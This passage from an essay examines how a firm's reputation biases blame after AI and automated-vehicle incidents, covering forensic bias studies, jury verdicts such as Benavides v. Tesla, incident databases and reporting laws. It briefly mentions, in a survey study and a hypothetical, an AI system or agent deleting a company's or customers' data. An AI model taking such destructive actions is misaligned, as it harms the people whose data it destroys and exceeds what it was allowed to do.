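Forensic examiners often answer a narrower question, such as whether two fingerprints match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The experiment was small, but a later systematic review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines (Innocence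 Project, 2019). *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) identifies ambiguity as one of the main factors in whether such bias changes a decision.

Background information can also affect which evidence investigators collect. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) cites research in which crime-scene investigators approached the same scene differently depending on whether they had heard that the death was a suicide or a violent one. Experts who review the case later cannot examine traces that nobody collected. None of this forensic research concerns companies or the causes of accidents, but it shows that outside information can change the factual judgments of even trained people.

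Some forensic scientists reply that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* contrasts this argument with William Thompson's analysis, which found that when irrelevant context leads examiners to declare a match on less evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase markedly.

Even when a developer's record is relevant, it can be counted twice if both the investigator and the jurors use it. Suppose software causes 25% of wall crashes in a typical firm's cars, which is odds of 1 to 3, and firm A's record doubles the odds to 2 to 3. After one of A's cars hits a wall, its data are twice as probable if the software failed as if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Counting the record once gives odds of 4 to 3, or 57%, that the software was at fault. But suppose the investigator's reading of the data is influenced by A's record, and the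 investigator reports that they are four times as probable under a software fault. Jurors who also take the record into account will arrive at 8 to 3, or 73%. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes how bias can enter at every stage of a case, from the first police officers at the scene to the parole board, and how it can build up in what it calls a "snowball".

Investigators could keep a developer's reputation from biasing how they read the evidence by dividing the work between two people. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) proposed practices to reduce bias in forensic laboratories, and some laboratories now withhold information that examiners do not need. After an AI incident, one analyst could read the logs and write down a conclusion before learning about the developer's past. Someone else could then combine that conclusion with the developer's record. Hiding the developer's name would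 be harder, since the logs might reveal it.

### Liability and penalties

Officials have better reasons to consider a firm's record once they have established what it did. If earlier penalties did not change the firm's conduct, the next one may need to be larger. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration can fine an employer up to ten times as much for a repeated violation as for a serious first one. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that courts should punish a defendant for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, "not for being an unsavory individual or business".

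After its San Francisco crash, Cruise paid fines for what it told officials, not for how its car behaved. In 2024, it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission for withholding information and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, probably much less than Cruise lost from the suspension of its permits. None of them depended on who caused the first collision, so they are part of Cruise's record on honesty but weak evidence about its software.

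In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) examined whether a good reputation reduces a company's penalty, using 131 US cases about bribes to foreign officials. They compared each penalty with the company's score for social responsibility, which covers matters such as charitable giving and treatment of employees. A company could gain a point by improving on one of roughly 60 indicators. After adjusting for industry and revenue from the bribes, they found that each extra point went with a 30% lower penalty, a reduction of about $6.6 million.

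Companies with high scores might have committed less serious bribery. To address this, Hong and colleagues used the volume of law in a company's home state, which predicts its social responsibility score but should not affect how its foreign subsidiaries behave. The estimated reduction then rose to 65%, or $14.3 million. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. An effect this large from one point on a 60-item score is hard to believe, and states with more law may differ in other ways that affect penalties. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), an earlier version of the research, put the difference at $2 million.

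These figures measure only penalties. Nearly all the companies settled, negotiating the penalty with prosecutors. Hong and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may give responsible companies the benefit of the doubt, or may accept less because they expect a jury to be lenient. They cite Cohen and Gurun's finding that companies facing jury trials direct advertising and good works to places where their jurors are likely to live.

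Juries seem to treat admired firms differently before and after deciding they did wrong. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) studied 556 jury verdicts in employment discrimination cases against large American companies. They measured a company's general status by its score in *Fortune*'s survey of admired companies, and its reputation as an employer by its place on the magazine's list of the best companies to work for. Juries found the company liable in 297 cases.

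High-status companies (one standard deviation above the average) were about 10% less likely to lose in court than low-status ones (one standard deviation below). When they did lose, the predicted award of punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, was $3.1 million, compared with $1.3 million for low-status companies. A reputation as a good employer did not affect the chance of losing, but it raised the predicted award from $1.3 million to $3.6 million.

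This pattern fits the halo effect while the facts are unclear, and expectancy violation once they are settled. McDonnell and King emphasise that the courts favour prestigious companies, but their figures suggest that prestige may not save a company money, because the larger awards against prestigious companies outweigh their better odds of winning. If a high-status company has a 48% chance of losing and a low-status one has a 58% chance, expected punitive damages are about $1.5 million for the high-status company and $0.8 million for the low-status one.

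The liability findings measure attribution more closely than the fines do, because jurors had to decide why the company had dismissed or passed over an employee. But a liability finding also includes a judgment that the company broke the law, and none of these cases concerned the physical cause of an accident. Admired companies may also have had stronger cases or better lawyers. McDonnell and King controlled for firms' size and profits but could not measure the strength of the evidence directly.

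A good reputation lowered penalties in the bribery cases but raised them in the discrimination cases, possibly because a prosecutor negotiating a settlement has to consider the risk of losing at trial, whereas jurors setting punitive damages have already found against the company. The results may also differ because a social responsibility score does not measure the same thing as a place among the most admired firms.

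### Juries in AI cases

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

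The 33% is the share of fault the jury assigned to Tesla, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. McGee admitted looking away, and the jury had to decide whether Tesla shared responsibility for the crash, including through how it designed and marketed the system. A company can bear part of the fault for a crash even if its software worked as intended.

Tesla has appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law.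 The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Tesla had a poor reputation for character when the jury reached its verdict, but one case cannot show whether that influenced the jury. Stewart and Gallegos noted before the verdict that Tesla had won other trials and had settled another fatal case in 2024. In their survey of potential jurors, people more comfortable with self-driving cars were more likely to blame the manufacturer first, perhaps because they expected more of the technology. A lawyer who assumed that enthusiasts would side with the manufacturer could therefore be mistaken.

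Jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, examined who receives the share of fault that people would otherwise assign to the AI. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four incidents involving generative AI, including one in which a system deleted a company's data. They divided fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Then they learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again.

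At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one incident. When they had to reassign that fault, they gave at least some of it to the victim or the user in 73% of judgments, rather than all of it to the deploying company. Much of this came from participants who increased everyone's share proportionally, but in 27% of judgments the victim or user gained more than a proportional increase would have given them. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. A victim's compensation can therefore depend on which candidates for blame the verdict form lists, even if jurors' view of the incident has not changed.

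The experiment also tested whether participants would adjust their findings to get the result they wanted. Some learned of rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change compensation, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Most did not adjust their findings, with only 10 of 258 judgments crossing such a threshold after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned of no such rule.

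None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the money when explaining their decisions. One raised the deploying company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could have to pay the user's share too. This participant explained the increase by assuming that the company had assured the user that the data would be safe, which was not in the story. Jurors might make such an assumption more readily about a company they already distrust, but the experiment did not vary the company's reputation.

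## Effects on incident records and learning

A jury's verdict determines who pays for an accident, but engineers at other companies can rarely learn from it what to change. For them to learn anything from the wall crash, someone has to notice that software may have been involved, report the crash, work out why it happened and record the cause where others can find it. A company or regulator then has to act on the finding.

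Reputation can affect each of these steps. A newspaper may cover the crash only because the manufacturer is notorious. An owner who distrusts the company may be more willing to file a complaint. An analyst may stop looking after finding the first cause that fits the company's image, and a database may still list that cause after investigators have rejected it. Rivals may then decide that the lesson applies only to companies of that kind.

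Small losses at each step add up. If 80% of the incidents that reach each of the five steps get past it, about 33 in 100 lead to a change in practice, compared with about 17 in 100 if the rate is 70%.

### Records built from news

The AI Incident Database relies on news reports and held 962 incidents in March 2025. Richards and colleagues found that at least one of 16 large technology companies was a developer or deployer in 35% of them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents for Tesla, the most of any deployer, ahead of Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Cruise had 12, although it ran only a few hundred cars.

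Readers cannot infer much about safety from these totals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Reputation mainly affects what share of a firm's harms reach the press. If a firm becomes notorious and that share rises from 10% to 20%, its recorded incidents double even though its products are as safe as before. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare trends, because a constant bias cancels out. But a firm's reputation can change within months, as Toyota's did in 2009, which would bias the trend too.

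A company that discloses harms can also look much less safe than one that publishes nothing, because its disclosures raise its own count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase must have come from three composite entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

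Firms that attract little coverage may never appear in the database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention to AI inflates the database's counts while routine failures increasingly go unreported, and that the underreporting probably has a much larger effect.

The OECD's monitor also relies on news, but AI models do most of the processing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, these models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model then writes a title and summary from three articles, chosen by their outlets' rankings. The summary is written when the incident is added. The system collects further articles for only four days, and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the articles.

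Four days may cover the peak of media interest, but investigations take much longer. The NTSB published its preliminary findings on the Katy crash after 26 days and its final report on the Spring crash after almost two years. The monitor therefore tends to preserve first accounts, as it did for the Katy crash, along with any influence reputation had on them.

Adjusting for the amount of news only partly solves the problem. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of reported incidents was increasing but their share of all AI news events was stable. Researchers could make the same adjustment for each firm, but a company with heavy coverage of its product launches would then look safer than one with as many reported incidents and less launch coverage.

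The AI Incident Database accepts later articles, but old ones can be filed under unexpected entries. The 2018 Trusted Reviews article that repeated the police view that Uber might not be at fault in Tempe appears under a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes.

Developers could correct these records, but few do. The database's editors began recording official responses in 2023. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports tagged as responses did not meet the database's definition. Some were statements to journalists, which often blamed the user or a third party. Even in the official responses, companies promised to improve without explaining what they had learned. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported fewer than 2%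 of these incidents.

### What companies must report

A firm's fame probably affects mandatory reporting less, but it may still increase the number of crashes the firm has to report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving within five days of receiving notice, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Notice includes news stories and unverified complaints, so a famous company may learn of more crashes.

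A company's incident records also depend on the data its cars send. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 that killed three people while Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance was on. Ford learned of one nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the other about a month later from the NTSB. Ford's cars sent it data, but the data didn't show whether an air bag had gone off.

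From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 driver-assistance crashes and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data that its cars sent automatically. The other 415 or so are still more than four times the next-highest manufacturer's total of 99. Better detection therefore explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. Tesla drivers may use driver assistance more, the system may perform worse, or the company's notoriety may bring in more complaints.

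NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a manufacturer can ask it to withhold the system's version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. After the wall crash, outsiders would probably want the written account most. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that companies should rarely be allowed to withhold the details of a crash on a public road.

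California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Mengesha and colleagues say both laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If an AI agent deleted a firm's customer files, its developer would almost certainly not have to report the incident under either law.

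| | NHTSA's order | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, and operators of automated vehicles | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 5 days for serious crashes | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force | Current version since June 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Public access | Most of each report | Reports exempt from the public records law | No duty to publish reports |

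*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the two states' deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a New York incident report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to state a cause.

California's exemption, which Counsel Stack reproduces, still lets officials share reports with the legislature and other parts of government. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must also report to the legislature every year, using only anonymous, combined information. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, because a report the public never sees cannot damage their reputation. But outsiders cannot use such a report to correct a mistaken first account, and other developers may never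 learn about a fault their own models share.

### Blaming the wrong firm's character

The solar-panel experiments by Chang and Rim suggest that a firm's bad record can draw attention away from faults that its rivals share. Driver monitoring may be an example. Critics have long accused Tesla of letting its drivers stop paying attention. Someone who attributed that problem to Tesla's character would have had no reason to check Ford's system, which had a similar weakness. In one of the two BlueCruise crashes, the driver looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. The NTSB found that even brief glances at the road reset the timer for Ford's distraction warning.

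After a fatal Tesla crash in California, the NTSB identified a problem that firms shared, and in 2020 it recommended driver-monitoring standards for all cars with driver assistance. In 2026 it was still calling for a US standard.

### Trusting Boeing

The opposite error is to trust a respected firm and blame whoever was using its product. People often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with flawed flight-control software, as an example. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the case resembles the wall crash because pilots and software could both move the same controls.

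On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Lion Air had a poor safety reputation, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016 along with other Indonesian airlines. After investigators published their preliminary report a month later, Boeing drew attention to the airline's maintenance and to whether the pilots had followed a procedure that another crew had used the day before.

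The software, called MCAS, relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. The sensor was giving false readings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Within about two weeks of the first crash, American pilots' unions and newspapers were already criticizing Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS, so it is wrong to claim that everyone blamed the airline until a second crash.

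The belief that pilots could manage the fault once they knew about it lasted longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered changes to the manuals but let the planes keep flying. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, MCAS again responded to a false reading, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

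Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals. They also included a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and weak coordination between the pilots. Those who had suspected the airline and crew were therefore partly right, but finding real mistakes by a firm with a bad reputation could have led them to stop looking for other causes.

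None of the official reports measured how much Boeing's reputation affected these decisions. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The FAA's confidence may therefore have come from false information and close working ties as much as from Boeing's reputation.

### The cost of admitting a fault

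A good reputation can also make a firm reluctant to report a fault. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild's *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006) found that, in US car recalls from 1975 to 1999, carmakers with better reputations for quality suffered a larger market penalty. This fits expectancy violation, although the study measured the market's response, not what buyers thought had caused the defects.

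A respected firm that faces a larger penalty for admitting a fault is not necessarily more likely to hide it, because being caught may also cost it more. Suppose admitting a fault would cost a respected firm $100 million and an ordinary firm $40 million, and being caught hiding it would cost either firm $400 million. If they care only about money, the respected firm will hide the fault when the chance of being caught is below 25%, and the ordinary firm when it is below 10%. But if being caught would cost the respected firm $1 billion, its threshold also falls to 10%. Rhee and Haunschild's result covers only the cost of admitting a fault.

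Regulators can change this calculation by making faults harder to hide, and they could also reward firms that come forward. Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found that carmakers had fewer forced recalls after voluntary recalls than after recalls required by regulators. They argued that firms learn less when they act under pressure, though carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may also be more careful to begin with.

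Public disclosure can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, which gives companies a reason to warn investors early. But general warnings are easy to write, and they found that only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warnings with details specific to the incident.

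### What might help

Good logs leave less room for reputation to influence a judgment, but only if outsiders can read them. Without Ford's help, the NTSB could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in the two crashes. In one of them, the BlueCruise module recorded no data about the crash. The NTSB (2026) has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to record when the system is on and what warnings it gives, and to automatically notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The European Union already requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

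Flight recorders have been used the longest. After the Lion Air crash, they let investigators show within a month that something had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. This is good evidence that recorders help investigators find causes, but no study appears to have tested whether they reduce the influence of a firm's reputation on who is blamed.

People may tell investigators more if the investigators cannot punish them. The NTSB cannot, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring air traffic controllers to report incidents and protecting them from punishment if they did. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before to more than 900 in the year after. Because the duty and the protection began together, we cannot tell how much each contributed. The scheme also protected individuals, whereas an AI developer may worry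 more about losing customers than about being fined.

Investigators could also begin their analysis without knowing the firm's name. The most direct test of hiding a company's name comes from academic publishing. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference each assessed by two reviewers who could see who had written it and two who could not. For papers of similar quality, seeing the names roughly doubled the odds of a favorable recommendation if the authors worked at a leading company. Hiding a firm's name from investigators is most feasible for incidents that have had little publicity.

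Barbara O'Brien (2009) gave people a mock police file and found that those who named a suspect early became biased towards believing that suspect was guilty. Having to write down why they might be wrong reduced this bias, but listing other suspects did not. An investigator who suspects a distrusted developer should therefore write down the evidence against that view, which may reduce bias more than adding the AI's user to a list of suspects.

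Investigators can also publish their disagreements so that readers can compare their explanations. International aviation rules let countries involved in an investigation comment on the draft report and have any rejected comments attached. After Ethiopia published its final report in 2022 on the second 737 MAX crash, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions.

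Finally, databases could make corrections as prominent as first accounts. The OECD could have its system rewrite a summary when investigators publish their findings, and mark the change at the top. No one appears to have tested this in an incident database, but laboratory research suggests how to word the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) told people that a warehouse fire had started near carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders, then told them that no paint or cylinders had been there. Many people still blamed these materials for the fire, but they did so less when they were also told of another likely cause, such as arson. A corrected entry for Katy should therefore say both that the driver had overridden the software and that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down.
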